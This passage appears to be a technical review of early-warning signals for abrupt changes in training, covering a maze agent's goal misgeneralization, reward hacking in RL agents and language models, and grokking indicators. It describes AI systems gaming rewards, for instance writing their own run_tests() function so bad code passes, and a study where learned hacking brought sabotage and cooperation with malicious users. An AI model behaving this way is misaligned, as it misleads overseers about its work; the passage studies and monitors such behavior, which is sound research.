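Removing about 20 of the 14,520 starts prevented many agents from learning the cheese policy in time, while removing starts elsewhere, as a control, did not. Measurements from the blind stage helped identify experience that matters two stages later. This is useful for understanding training, but it does not forecast when an agent will switch. Elliott and colleagues did not test whether agents with larger susceptibilities at these starts switched earlier.

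They also added training starts at α = 1 with the mouse directly to the right of the cheese. When these made up 30 percent of the starts, "right" became the only distinguished direction in 77 of 100 agents, compared with about 15 percent of agents trained without them.

Activation steering tests whether such differences affect how the network works. An experimenter records the network's internal activity for one position, then moves the cheese to the opposite side of the mouse and records it again. Adding a large enough multiple of the difference to the original activity makes the agent turn away from the cheese. At the second fully connected layer, the directions identified using the susceptibilities needed a larger multiple on average in 76 percent of 79 agents. The result was similar in the layer before it and in the third convolutional block, but absent in the second block and slightly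 reversed in the first.

The two methods do not always agree. At α = 0.5, agents were harder to steer when the mouse was to the right of the cheese or below it, even when their susceptibilities did not distinguish those directions. At α = 1, the clusters had almost disappeared by the end of training, but the difference in steering remained. Susceptibilities therefore capture only part of a real internal difference.

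### Did anything move before regret fell?

Neither study establishes an early warning. The learning coefficient rose rapidly as regret fell, and Elliott and colleagues report no lead time between the two. Measuring a lead time would require closely spaced checkpoints around each switch and a precise definition of when the switch begins. Elliott and colleagues count an agent as following a policy once its distance from that policy is within 15 percent of the maximum possible. Tightening this threshold to 8.5 percent lengthened the measured interval between the blind and corner policies by up to 43 percent, so a short lead time could depend on the choice of threshold.

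The coefficient often declined slowly while agents followed the corner policy, before they switched to the cheese policy. But it also declined under the cheese policy, even though no further switch followed, so an alarm based on this decline would keep giving false warnings.

Elliott and colleagues also estimated the coefficient using only starts with the cheese in the corner, where the corner and cheese policies both have zero regret, so ordinary testing would miss a switch between them. The estimate was much noisier than usual, but it often spiked or changed slope when the agent switched. Someone who could test the agent only with cheese in the corner might therefore notice a change in how it behaves elsewhere. The signal appeared around the time of the switch, so it could help detect a change but not yet anticipate one.

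The studies also did not test for critical slowing down. The follow-up measured the total curvature of the regret, which is related to recovery speed, but only after agents had reached the cheese policy. Total curvature is also a poor indicator of slowing down, because a flattening direction can go unnoticed in the total when other directions are steep.

The two-copy test described for frozen controllers would also work as a direct test in the middle of training, with a small push to one copy's weights. The experimenter would have to compare the copies' policies rather than their weights, because many directions in weight space have no effect on behavior, and a push along them need not fade. At the training speed of the original study, 100 updates for both copies would take about four minutes on one graphics processor, compared with five hours to estimate the coefficient at one checkpoint.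 In the follow-up suite, 9 of 105 agents never learned the cheese policy, so such an experiment would probably also include cases without a switch, which are needed to measure false alarms.

### From a small grid to larger tasks

All of this evidence comes from one small environment, which Elliott and colleagues chose because agents learn it in clear stages. The theory relies on the environment's moves being deterministic. The main theorem assumes that no episode can earn more than the best average return from its starting position. Most environments with chance events break this assumption, because a lucky episode can beat the average. The coefficient is also meaningful only near a local minimum of the regret, so it is hardest to interpret during a switch.

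The link between the ideal learner and real training remains unproven. It is also unproven for [geometric indicators in supervised learning], where a network learns from labeled examples.

A more practical obstacle is the amount of computation required. Sampling for the follow-up study took about 9,000 hours of graphics-processor time, three times as much as training all the agents. In this grid, researchers can calculate the regret of each sampled network exactly. In a larger task, they would have to estimate it from new episodes for every sample, which adds noise and takes more computation. For language models trained with human feedback, Elliott and colleagues suggest replacing regret with something that takes less computation, such as a learned estimate of future reward.

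## Reward hacking that appears suddenly

The mouse that kept running to an empty corner learned the wrong goal because the cheese was always in that corner during training. Reward hacking comes instead from a flaw in the reward, which lets an agent score well without doing what its designers wanted. A small or barely trained agent may still do the intended task because it hasn't found anything that scores higher, so the flaw can go unexploited for a long time.

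### Larger networks and flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulations: cars on a highway, social-distancing rules during a COVID epidemic, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed rewards, or proxies. Some gave the wrong weight to one of the designers' aims, some replaced an aim with a different measure of the same idea, and one measured traffic on only part of the road. They trained the agents on the proxy and then scored them on the true reward.

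The main control parameter was the number of weights in the network, which varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task. The true reward fell with five of the nine proxies. In four of those five cases, it fell abruptly and the agent's behavior changed qualitatively. Pan and colleagues call these four cases phase transitions, using the term in its looser machine-learning sense.

In the highway example, the designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks let a car merge from the ramp, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which raised the average speed but left its passengers stuck.

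Suppose, for example, that 20 cars travel at 30 meters per second and a merging car would slow everyone to 28. If it merges, the average speed is 28. If it stops and the others keep their speed, the average over all 21 cars is about 28.6. Stopping gives the higher average whenever merging would slow the traffic by more than about 1.4 meters per second, whatever the size of the neural network. A small network could probably also learn to stop the car, since the behavior is so simple. The jump may therefore reflect which of the two strategies training finds, rather than a change in which one is best.

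An experimenter can therefore use the value gap described earlier to check for the hack without a large network. They could program a car to stop on the ramp and compare its proxy score with that of a small trained agent. This would show that the hack earns a higher proxy score, but not how large an agent must be to find it.

The COVID case is less clear-cut. The proxy included health and economic harm but left out political harm. Larger networks tightened the rules earlier, before hospitals filled up, which kept both intensive-care use and the average severity of the rules low. Whether this is a failure depends on how much weight one gives to public anger about restrictions that seem premature.

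Even in agents that hacked, the proxy and the true reward were usually strongly and positively correlated across episodes, so a high correlation is poor evidence that an agent isn't hacking. A stable proxy is poor evidence too, because the true reward can fall while the proxy stays flat. This happened when Pan and colleagues let the traffic agent choose its acceleration more finely.

The sharpness of the four transitions is harder to establish. Pan and colleagues later tested detectors on collections of at most 23 policies per task. If 23 networks were spread evenly over a thousandfold range of sizes, each would be about 1.4 times as large as the one before, and a smooth change that took place entirely between two neighboring sizes would look like a jump. Because runs of the same size can also differ by chance, distinguishing a threshold from a steep but smooth change would take many runs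 at each of several closely spaced sizes.

### Comparing an agent with a trusted one

Because the transitions came with little warning, Pan and colleagues built Polynomaly, a benchmark for methods of detecting them. It provides a trusted policy, usually a small network with acceptable behavior, and a set of other policies to classify as acceptable or problematic without seeing the true reward. Their detectors run the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, measure the distance between the two policies' distributions of actions in the current situation. They then take either the average or the range of these distances over the episode.

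The table gives the AUROC of three such detectors. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen problematic policy than to a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would give 50 percent. Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger are standard measures of the distance between distributions.

| Task and flaw | Policies (problematic) | Average Jensen-Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
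|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weight | 10 (7) | 81% | 81% | 76% |
| Merging, speed measured on part of the road | 16 (9) | 75% | 75% | 57% |
| Merging, speed instead of commute time | 23 (7) | 53% | 55% | 71% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weight | 12 (9) | 89% | 89% | 74% |
| COVID, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45% | 60% | 88% |

No detector works well on every task. For COVID, performance ranges from slightly worse than guessing to good, depending on the statistic. One possible reason is that the large networks differ from the trusted one mainly during a short period early in an outbreak, and averaging over 200 days would dilute that difference. But the sample is tiny. The 6 problematic and 7 acceptable policies form only 42 pairs, of which the best detector ranked 37 correctly and the worst 19. If an experimenter tried several statistics and kept the best, its score would be partly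 due to chance.

The labels make the task easier than it would be in practice, because one author judged each policy by its true reward and left out the ambiguous ones, which are the policies a gradual transition would produce. The detectors also work only once the problematic policy exists, so they can help find a transition that has already happened. Pan and colleagues did not test whether the distance from the trusted policy grows before the true reward falls.

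### When hacking begins in a language model

Researchers can follow reward hacking in language models through a single training run, so the system being studied is now the learning process. They first have to decide when hacking begins, which is difficult if nobody can observe the true quality of an answer.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by building the flaw into the reward themselves. In rubric-based training, a second language model, the judge, scores each answer against a list of criteria. They used one judge for quality and another that added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a particular feature, such as certain words, a fixed three-part format, a blessing, or praise of the answer itself. The model in training, Qwen3-4B, received only the sum of the two scores,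 but the experimenters could see each score separately.

One study dates the onset of hacking to the first step at which two measures both exceed their thresholds. The first is the gap between the total score and the quality score, and the second is the share of top-scoring answers with the planted feature. The study tried 12 pairs of thresholds, with the required share between 15 and 30 percent, and took the most common result as the onset. The range of results shows how gradual the change was.

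| Training data and rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Range over thresholds | Odds ratio, first 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions, blessings | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Health questions, certain words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Instructions, certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions, three-part format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Health questions, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
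| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

Hacking began suddenly in several runs, but gradually in the run that rewarded a format. The share of answers with the rewarded format took about 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30 percent, and changing the size of the bonus hardly affected this. Wang and colleagues think the format is hard for a small model to write. When they asked the untrained model for it directly, the model succeeded 66 percent of the time, compared with at least 95 percent for the other features. In two further runs, hacking never appeared.

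The last column is the closest thing to an advance warning in this study. It shows how common the feature was in good answers relative to poor ones before any hacking began. A ratio above 1 means good answers had the feature more often, so training on quality alone would tend to spread it. Features with low ratios took off later, which fits this explanation. But the pattern comes from six runs, and Wang and colleagues found it after the fact. The ratio does not predict whether hacking will occur, and it cannot be used to estimate when hacking will take off without other runs for comparison.

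They also built a monitoring agent that reads training logs with the hidden scores removed and compares early answers with late ones. The better of its two versions was off by a total of 120 steps across the six onsets, with 82 of those steps in the gradual format run. A simpler monitor that judged each checkpoint on its own failed to detect hacking in three of the six cases. Both monitors used logs from completed runs, so they located the onsets rather than predicting them.

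### Why a rare behavior seems to erupt

A sharp onset does not require a sudden change in how the model learns. Let p be the share of responses that hack, and suppose that training raises the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by a constant amount s at each step. The time it takes to go from a share p₁ to a share p₂ is then

t = [log(p₂/(1 − p₂)) − log(p₁/(1 − p₁))]/s

Going from 0.1 to 10 percent takes 4.7/s, and going from 10 to 90 percent takes 4.4/s. The table uses s = 0.1 and 256 responses per training step.

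| Step | Share of responses that hack | Expected hacks per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.3 |
| 23 | 1% | 2.5 |
| 47 | 10% | 25 |
| 69 | 50% | 128 |
| 91 | 90% | 230 |

The share of hacking, p, stays close to zero for 40 steps and then rises quickly until hacking dominates. Its log-odds rise by a constant amount, s, per step throughout the run, so they form a straight line on a graph. The share itself changes by about s·p(1 − p) per step, which is 250 times as much at 50 percent as at 0.1 percent.

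If hacking earns more reward from the start, the honest policy is unstable from the start, and the model has been moving away from it all along. No stable state disappears when hacking suddenly becomes common, so there is no slowing recovery to detect. The variance of the hack-or-no-hack label rises as p nears 50 percent, but this is true of any yes-or-no result.

The useful warning is the early frequency of hacking together with its growth rate. In the example, the experimenters would have seen about 23 hacks by step 23, with the 50 percent mark still 46 steps away. Fitting an exponential curve to these hacks would estimate s with a standard error of roughly 35 percent. By step 34, with 35 steps left, they would have seen about 74 hacks, and the error would fall to around 15 percent. These figures assume a detector that recognizes every hack and raises very few false alarms, since even a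 1 percent false alarm rate would hide most of this early growth.

Behaviors too rare to sample give no such warning. If a model hacks once in a million responses, a run with 256 responses per step would take about 3,900 steps on average to produce the first hack. Training can't directly reinforce a response that hasn't occurred, so when the growth starts depends partly on luck and can differ widely between otherwise identical runs.

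The growth rate may also rise as hacking spreads. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* derives an update in which a response's probability changes in proportion to the probability itself times a factor that depends on the rewards, plus noise. Biologists use equations of this form, called replicator dynamics, to describe competing types in a population. If the factor is constant for hacks and for honest answers, the log-odds of hacking grow at a constant rate. But the factor generally depends on the model's current behavior.

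In the earlier two-action example without an entropy bonus, the log-odds grow at the rate D·p(1 − p). Raising p from 0.1 to 10 percent takes about 1,000/D of training time, while raising it from 10 to 90 percent takes only 27/D. Someone who measured the growth rate at 1 percent and extrapolated the log-odds linearly would expect p to reach 50 percent after another 464/D, but it would actually get there after 108/D. A forecast from early growth therefore has to use the right growth law, just as a forecast from recovery rates has to use the right kind of bifurcation.

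### Forecasting the onset before training

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) estimates the growth law from other training runs. It defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses hack. This onset usually comes later than the one Wang and colleagues would report for the same run, because their thresholds are at most 30 percent and apply only to top-scoring answers.

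Deng and colleagues recorded 325 runs in which two Qwen3 models, one with 0.6 billion parameters and one with 4 billion, learned to solve programming problems that contain one of two loopholes. In the first, the prompt mentions a function called run_tests() without showing it, and a model can earn full reward by writing its own run_tests() that passes bad code. In the second, code can earn the reward even if it handles only the examples printed in the prompt.

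A model's hacking rate before training was not enough to predict the onset. Some models that hacked more at first took longer to reach a 50 percent hacking rate. Even for the same starting model, the onset changed with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of responses per problem, and it varied between repeated runs.

SimHack replaces the network with a much simpler system. For each problem, it stores the probabilities that the model will answer correctly, hack, or do something else. One simulated training step works as follows:

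- The simulator picks the problems that the planned run would use at that step.
- It draws a random set of outcomes for each problem from the stored probabilities.
- It changes the log-odds of correct answers and hacks for every problem, including those not in the batch, according to which outcomes earned more reward than the others for the same problem.

Fitting the simulator to real runs sets the size of these changes. The effect of one problem on another matters because a model that learns to hack on one may start to hack on others. To forecast a new run, SimHack needs sample responses from the starting model but doesn't need to train it. Repeating the simulation gives a distribution of onset times.

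In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to 10 runs of the small model and forecast eight training setups for the larger one. They compared it with the simple alternative of using five real runs of each setup to predict five others.

| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Error for the early onsets (20th percentile) | 7.9% | 8.3% |
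| Rank correlation across setups | 0.85 | 0.67 |

SimHack's simulation can beat real runs of the same setup because identical runs differ so much that the median of five is a noisy estimate, while SimHack takes its median from 100 simulated runs. Its advantage nearly disappears for early onsets, which matter most to someone who wants to stop in time. One setup, with a low learning rate, has an error of zero for both methods, probably because no run reached 50 percent and all of them counted as ending at the last step. Without that setup, the average error would be about 13 percent for SimHack and 27 percent for the real runs.

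The method takes relatively little computing time. The 10 small runs took about 133 hours of GPU time, while a single run of the larger model took about 49. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four promising orders for the problems, then tested them in real training. On average, hacking began 96.6 percent later with these orders than with four standard ones.

SimHack predicts the onset of reward hacking in a run that has not begun. But it learns from reference runs in which models had already found the same loophole on the same problems, so its data come from both before and after the onset. It cannot forecast a hack that is absent from the reference runs or that the detector does not recognize.

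The simulations and experiments also suggest that hacking starts earlier with more responses per problem, which Deng and colleagues attribute to a better chance of discovering the hack. The growth calculation can make this more precise. Their training algorithm, GRPO, scores each response relative to the others for the same problem and divides by the standard deviation. If one of G responses hacks and only that one earns the reward, its score is √(G − 1), or 3.9 for 16 responses and 7.9 for 64. At a hacking rate of 0.1 percent, a group of 16 contains a hack 1.6 percent of the time and a group of 64 about 6 percent. Averaged over many groups, each step raises the log-odds of hacking about twice as much with 64 responses as with 16. Since each step also uses four times as many responses, hacking would start after fewer steps but more responses in total.

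### When honest answers stop competing

Training on easy problems first also made hacking start earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest that hard problems are then concentrated late in training, when correct answers are rare and compete little with hacks. If they are right, the honest policy can become unstable partway through a run, and critical slowing down is possible after all.

Suppose honest attempts earn the reward with probability c and hacks earn it with probability e. In the simplest model, the log-odds of hacking grow at a rate proportional to e − c. While c is larger, training removes any hacks that appear. As the problems get harder and c falls below e, hacks begin to spread. The all-honest and all-hacking policies exchange stability at c = e, in a transcritical bifurcation. A KL penalty would blur this transition, as in the earlier model of the unreliable checker.

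An experimenter could test for this by training a copy of the model until it hacks in 1 percent of its responses, returning it to normal training on problems of a fixed difficulty, and timing how long the hacks take to fade. With e = 0.5, the rates of decline at c = 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 are in the ratio 3:2:1, and a straight line through them reaches zero at c = 0.5. Every test should start from the same share of hacks, in case the rate depends on it. Neither Deng and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report such an experiment. The experimenter would get a warning before hacking becomes advantageous, but only for hacks they already know how to plant.

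### How traits spread

The same reasoning applies to any trait of a model's responses, including ones that nobody rewards on purpose. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let z be the trait score of a response, for example 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it does not, and let ω be the factor by which one training step multiplies the probability of that response. If the trait score of each response is fixed, the average trait level T changes by

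ΔT = covariance of ω and z

For a yes-or-no trait whose log-odds grow at a small rate s, this is approximately s·p(1 − p), as in the calculation for hacking. The equation also shows that a trait can spread without increasing the reward, provided that responses with the trait tend to earn more for other reasons. This is the "hitchhiking" in the paper's title, and it fits the finding of Wang and colleagues that features common in good answers grew rapidly early on. In the paper's simulations, which use a finite set of prompts and responses, the rewards stay fixed and only the choice of which responses carry the trait varies. The reward follows the same curve every time but the trait follows different ones, so a graph of the reward cannot show which traits are spreading.

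Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), co-written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a more general theory. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantitatively describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. One prediction is that more varied training, with the same total computation, favors strategies that work in many environments. One such strategy is to seek reward itself, by working out what the grader rewards and producing it.

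*Physics of RL* finds in a toy model that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be for it to dominate. The threshold is nearly a straight line when both quantities are on logarithmic scales. A short calculation, separate from that model, shows how such a line can arise. Suppose each of n environments has its own trick, which the agent starts out using with probability a, while a general strategy with starting probability b works in all of them. If the use of a strategy grows in proportion to how often the agent tries it, a trick takes off after a time proportional to n/a, because the agent sees its environment only once in n steps. The general strategy takes off after a time proportional to 1/b, so it takes off first when n is greater than a/b. With a = 1 percent and b = 0.01 percent, the threshold is 100 environments.

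At this threshold, training starts on a different side of a basin boundary, while the two strategies earn the same reward and both final policies remain stable. The outcome depends heavily on how often the untrained model uses each strategy. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates this dependence, which it calls "rich-get-richer" dynamics. Predicting the outcome would require measuring these starting frequencies, but the rarer strategy might not appear in any sample of practical size.

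The evidence that real training favors reward-seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of one model, saved at different points in training, that its grader and another authority, such as its users, wanted different things. Later versions sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. A theory of how traits spread has to explain both results, perhaps by differences in how common reward-seeking was at the start or how varied the training was.

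Reward hacking can also lead to other misbehavior. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a language model information about reward hacks and then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train its own models. When the model learned to hack, its scores on tests for wider misbehavior rose sharply. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and tried to sabotage code, although the training did not reward these behaviors. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable largely prevented the wider misbehavior, though the model still learned to hack.

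The simple form of the Price equation does not cover this case, because it describes how training selects among responses to the training prompts, and the wider misbehavior appeared in other situations. The result makes early growth in hacking more important to anyone monitoring a training run, because the hacking rate may be the easiest part of a larger change to measure. However, the hacking rate does not give advance warning of the wider misbehavior, which rose at about the same time.

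### Signals inside the model

A monitor that reads a model's internal activity might detect hacking before it shows in the text. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) tested this on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions. They recorded the activity in the last four layers and used sparse autoencoders to break it down into simpler features. A linear classifier learned to tell from these features which version had produced each token.

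The team then tested the monitor on model versions it had not seen, trained on mixtures with 5, 10, 50 or 90 percent hacking examples. The average score generally rose with the share of hacking examples, though it leveled off in Qwen. The team also compared the monitor's individual decisions with judgments of the finished answers by another language model, GPT-4o. The F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 for the mixtures.

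The timing of the signal depended on the model. When the models reasoned before answering, Llama's signal was high early in the reasoning and then fell, whereas Qwen's rose toward the end. Falcon resembled Qwen when the training mixture contained few hacking examples, but its signal was steadier when the mixture contained many. An alarm based only on the first part of the reasoning would therefore work better for Llama than for Qwen.

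"Early" here means early within one response, after the model has already learned to hack. The final decision averages the score over all of the reasoning, so it can come before the answer but not before the reasoning ends. If the model answers without reasoning first, the average covers the whole answer, so there is no lead time.

Wilhelm and colleagues did not follow a model through training, so they did not test whether internal activity changes earlier in training. One could test this by applying a fixed monitor to a series of checkpoints and seeing whether its score rises before the hacking rate does. However, the classifier learned to distinguish two versions of a model rather than hacking from honest answers. It may partly respond to the style of the training examples, in which case a change in style during an ordinary training run could set it off. A fair test would also compare the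 monitor with the growth curve of the hacks. If counting hacks already gives 46 steps of notice, an internal signal is useful only if it appears sooner or works for hacks that the detector misses.

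## Warning signs before delayed generalization

Many proposed warning signals for training come from supervised learning and concern grokking. A network that groks fits its training examples early, fails on new ones for a long time, and then learns to handle them well, often abruptly. Researchers first reported this in 2022 in small networks that learned modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 97.

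Grokking is a useful test for indicators meant to monitor agents. Experimenters can define the event to predict as the step at which accuracy on new examples passes some threshold. Runs can also be short, at about five minutes each in Truong, Truong and colleagues' (2026) *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*. Turning off weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, often produces runs that never generalize and can serve as controls. The setting is easier than reinforcement learning in one respect, because the training data stay the same whatever the network does. An indicator that fails here is therefore unlikely to do better with agents.

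An indicator is more credible if the researchers fixed its threshold in advance, if it gives no warning in runs that never generalize, and if changing it changes when generalization occurs. It should also predict generalization better than two simple measures, elapsed training time and the weight norm (the overall size of the weights).

### The order of two updates

Yongzhong Xu's indicator, the commutator defect, measures whether the order of training steps matters. Starting from the current weights, one trains on a batch of examples A and then on a batch B, returns to the start, and trains on B and then A. The defect is the distance between the two results, scaled by the sizes of the two updates:

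D = |θ_AB − θ_BA| / (|ηg_A| · |ηg_B|)

Here g is the gradient on a batch and η is the step size. The order makes no difference if the gradient is the same everywhere, and matters more as the loss landscape becomes more curved.

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) tests the defect as a warning sign on two tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In Dyck, it tracks how many parentheses are still open. The threshold is crossed when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its starting level. Xu had already used this rule for modular arithmetic, so it was fixed in advance. The defect crossed the threshold before generalization in all 15 Dyck runs that grokked and in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked. In the remaining SCAN run, it never crossed the threshold.

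The length of the warning depends heavily on the criterion for generalization. For some training settings, Xu reports both the first step with 95 percent accuracy and the step at which accuracy reached 98 percent and stayed there for three tests in a row.

| Task and random seed | Alarm (step) | First 95% accuracy | Sustained 98% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck, 42 | 200 | 600 | 2,900 |
| Dyck, 137 | 200 | 1,400 | 4,400 |
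| Dyck, 2024 | 200 | 1,000 | 7,500 |
| SCAN, 42 | 700 | 3,000 | 6,500 |
| SCAN, 137 | 1,700 | 4,000 | 7,000 |
| SCAN, 2024 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 7,200 |

The average lead time is about 4,700 steps on Dyck and 5,800 on SCAN with the stricter definition, compared with 800 and 2,000 with the looser one. Most of the longer lead therefore comes after the network first reaches 95 percent accuracy.

The alarm also gives little indication of when generalization will come. Across all learning rates on SCAN, it went off between steps 700 and 3,000, while generalization came between steps 1,700 and 115,000. In two runs with the same learning rate, the alarm went off at step 1,500, but one network generalized at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. An alarm that always went off at step 1,000 would have preceded generalization in all 12 SCAN runs, while the defect did so in 11. Xu emphasizes that the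 lead time grows faster than the grokking time, with a fitted exponent of 1.18 on SCAN. The lead time of the fixed alarm also grows faster, with an exponent of about 1.21 between the fastest and slowest runs.

The defect's formula may be one reason for the early alarm. The numerator is roughly curvature times one gradient, and the denominator contains two gradients, so the defect behaves like curvature divided by gradient size. Gradients often shrink after a network has fitted its training data, as *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) describes for grokking. The defect could then rise without a change in curvature.

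Xu reports no false positives in six runs without weight decay, but this means only that none of those runs generalized. The alarm may still have gone off in them. The evidence from modular arithmetic is less favorable. In Xu's *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), the defect grew 30 to 50 times on two tasks that the network never learned to generalize. *Low-Dimensional Execution Manifolds in Transformer Learning Dynamics* (2026) found that the defect keeps growing even after training has converged.

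Changing the defect affected when models generalized, but the effect varied by task. On Dyck, a single push in a direction that raises the defect brought generalization forward from about step 2,900 to 1,500. On SCAN, such a push prevented generalization within the training budget, while models given milder noise generalized at about step 8,500, compared with 9,500 to 17,500 in unmodified runs. Raising the defect had no effect on modular arithmetic. Lowering it delayed or prevented generalization on all three tasks, but Xu lowered it by restricting or penalizing updates outside a few directions, which could slow many kinds of learning.

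### Spectral entropy

Truong and colleagues look at the activity in the layer just before a network's output. They record it for 512 training examples and find its principal directions, the independent directions along which it varies. If p_k is the share of the variance in direction k, and there are d directions, the normalized spectral entropy is

H = −Σ p_k log p_k / log d

It is 1 when the variance is spread evenly over all directions and 0 when it lies in a single one.

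Truong and colleagues set the critical entropy threshold at 0.609, the average entropy when test accuracy reached 99 percent in ten runs on modular addition. Entropy had started near 0.78. The threshold therefore comes from the same runs it is supposed to predict, and a typical run reaches it only at generalization. Their reported lead time of 1,020 steps comes from a different rule, which requires entropy to drop by more than 0.05 within five measurements. This rule gave advance warning in only 5 of 10 runs when networks learned to combine rearrangements of five objects.

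They also use the distance from the threshold to forecast how much training remains. The reported error of 3 to 4 percent applies just before generalization, when predicting that it would happen immediately would have been almost exactly right. A more useful figure is the 95 percent prediction interval, which is about plus or minus 6,000 steps for runs that took 14,360 steps on average.

The entropy forecast predicted remaining time better than the weight norm did, with distance from the threshold explaining 51 percent of the variance, compared with 7 percent for the norm. But the comparison did not include elapsed time as a predictor. The reported confidence interval for the average grokking time implies a standard deviation of about 4,000 steps between runs, in which case elapsed time alone would explain roughly 40 percent of the variance.

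Low entropy can also be a false alarm. In a simpler type of network, a multilayer perceptron, entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, yet test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps.

To test whether the fall in entropy matters, Truong and colleagues mixed 10 percent of another example's activity into each example's activity during training. This delayed generalization by about 5,000 steps. When they also kept the weight norm on its usual course, the delay was about 8,300 steps, so a change in the norm does not explain the effect. They acknowledge that the mixing could still have made the task harder in other ways. All ten networks in the first test eventually generalized, so either the mixing only postponed the fall in entropy or the fall is not necessary for generalization.

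### The effective dimension of gradients

Ping Wang borrows a method from the physics of earthquakes and sandpiles. Wang connects a network's weights in a random graph and assigns each weight its entry in the gradient. Any entry above a threshold, set at the largest 10 percent, passes 30 percent of its value to its neighbors, which may push them over the threshold too. The size of the avalanche is the number of times this happens. Wang repeats this for networks with different numbers of weights, N, and measures how the largest avalanche grows with N. If it grows as N^D, then D is the effective dimension. Independent random gradients give D = 1.

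Wang (2026) reports in *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* that, on modular addition, D averaged 1.12 before generalization and 0.92 after it. In Wang's *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026), D instead rose from 0.90 to 1.20 in small networks that learned XOR, a logical function with four possible inputs. Those networks trained on all four inputs and had no separate test set, so their sudden improvement was not delayed generalization.

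Crossing D = 1 cannot serve as an alarm, even though the value is a natural threshold to fix in advance. For modular addition, there is no clear crossing in ordinary training time. The crossing appears only after Wang aligns the runs by when each one grokked, which nobody knows beforehand. D also describes a group of networks of different sizes, so it cannot be measured in a single run.

The controls are more encouraging. Networks that never generalized kept D above 1. After 100 passes through the training data (epochs), their D was 1.75, compared with 1.02 for networks that did generalize. Wang says the groups separate 100 to 200 epochs before generalization. However, grokking times ranged from 29 to 3,000 epochs, so some successful networks may already have generalized by epoch 100. The two groups also had different ranges of network width, which could explain part of the gap in D.

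### A fixed alarm on new runs

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) report the strictest test in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*. They track the probabilities that a network gives to the correct answers for 100 training examples. Over short windows of training, they fit a linear rule for how the distribution of these probabilities changes. They raise an alarm when the error of this fit, called the residual, is more than ten times the run's own baseline in two consecutive windows.

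This rule was fixed before it was applied to modular-addition runs with new random seeds. It detected 4 of the 5 runs that grokked, with a median lead time of 1,068 steps (95 percent confidence interval 142 to 2,426). It also raised an alarm in 6 of the 12 runs that did not grok, so most of its alarms were false. On another set of seeds, the same rule detected no grokking runs.

The residual ranked grokking runs above the others about 93 percent of the time, so much of the difficulty is in choosing a threshold that works for new runs. Wang, Ying and Kanamori also found that the weight norm strongly predicted which runs would grok. They recommend the residual for finding periods of training to examine more closely, but not as a general predictor.

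### A later collapse

Networks can also lose the ability to generalize after gaining it. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained a network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for ten million steps without weight decay. Test accuracy peaked at around one million steps and then fell to about 50 percent, while training accuracy remained perfect. They found a similar collapse in a network trained on modular addition and call the effect anti-grokking. For anyone who monitors agents, this is more worrying than delayed generalization, because a system that has passed its tests gets worse with further training.

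The program WeightWatcher examines a model's weights without needing training or test data. It randomly shuffles the entries of a weight matrix and calculates the eigenvalues of the resulting correlation matrix. For ordinary random entries, theory gives an upper limit on these eigenvalues. An eigenvalue far above the limit is called a "correlation trap" and is a sign that the matrix's entries have an abnormal distribution, which shuffling does not change. The program also fits a power law to the large eigenvalues of the original, unshuffled matrix. According to the theory behind the program, an exponent α below 2 indicates overfitting.

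| Training steps | Traps, first layer | Traps, second layer | Average α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 2.9 |
| 10,000,000 | 7.5 | 1 | 1.1 |

Both thresholds come from theory. The traps were absent while the network generalized well and appeared at about the time of the collapse, and α fell below 2 just after it. Prakash and Martin show one layer with a single trap right before the collapse, so a short warning may be possible, but they do not measure how long it would be.

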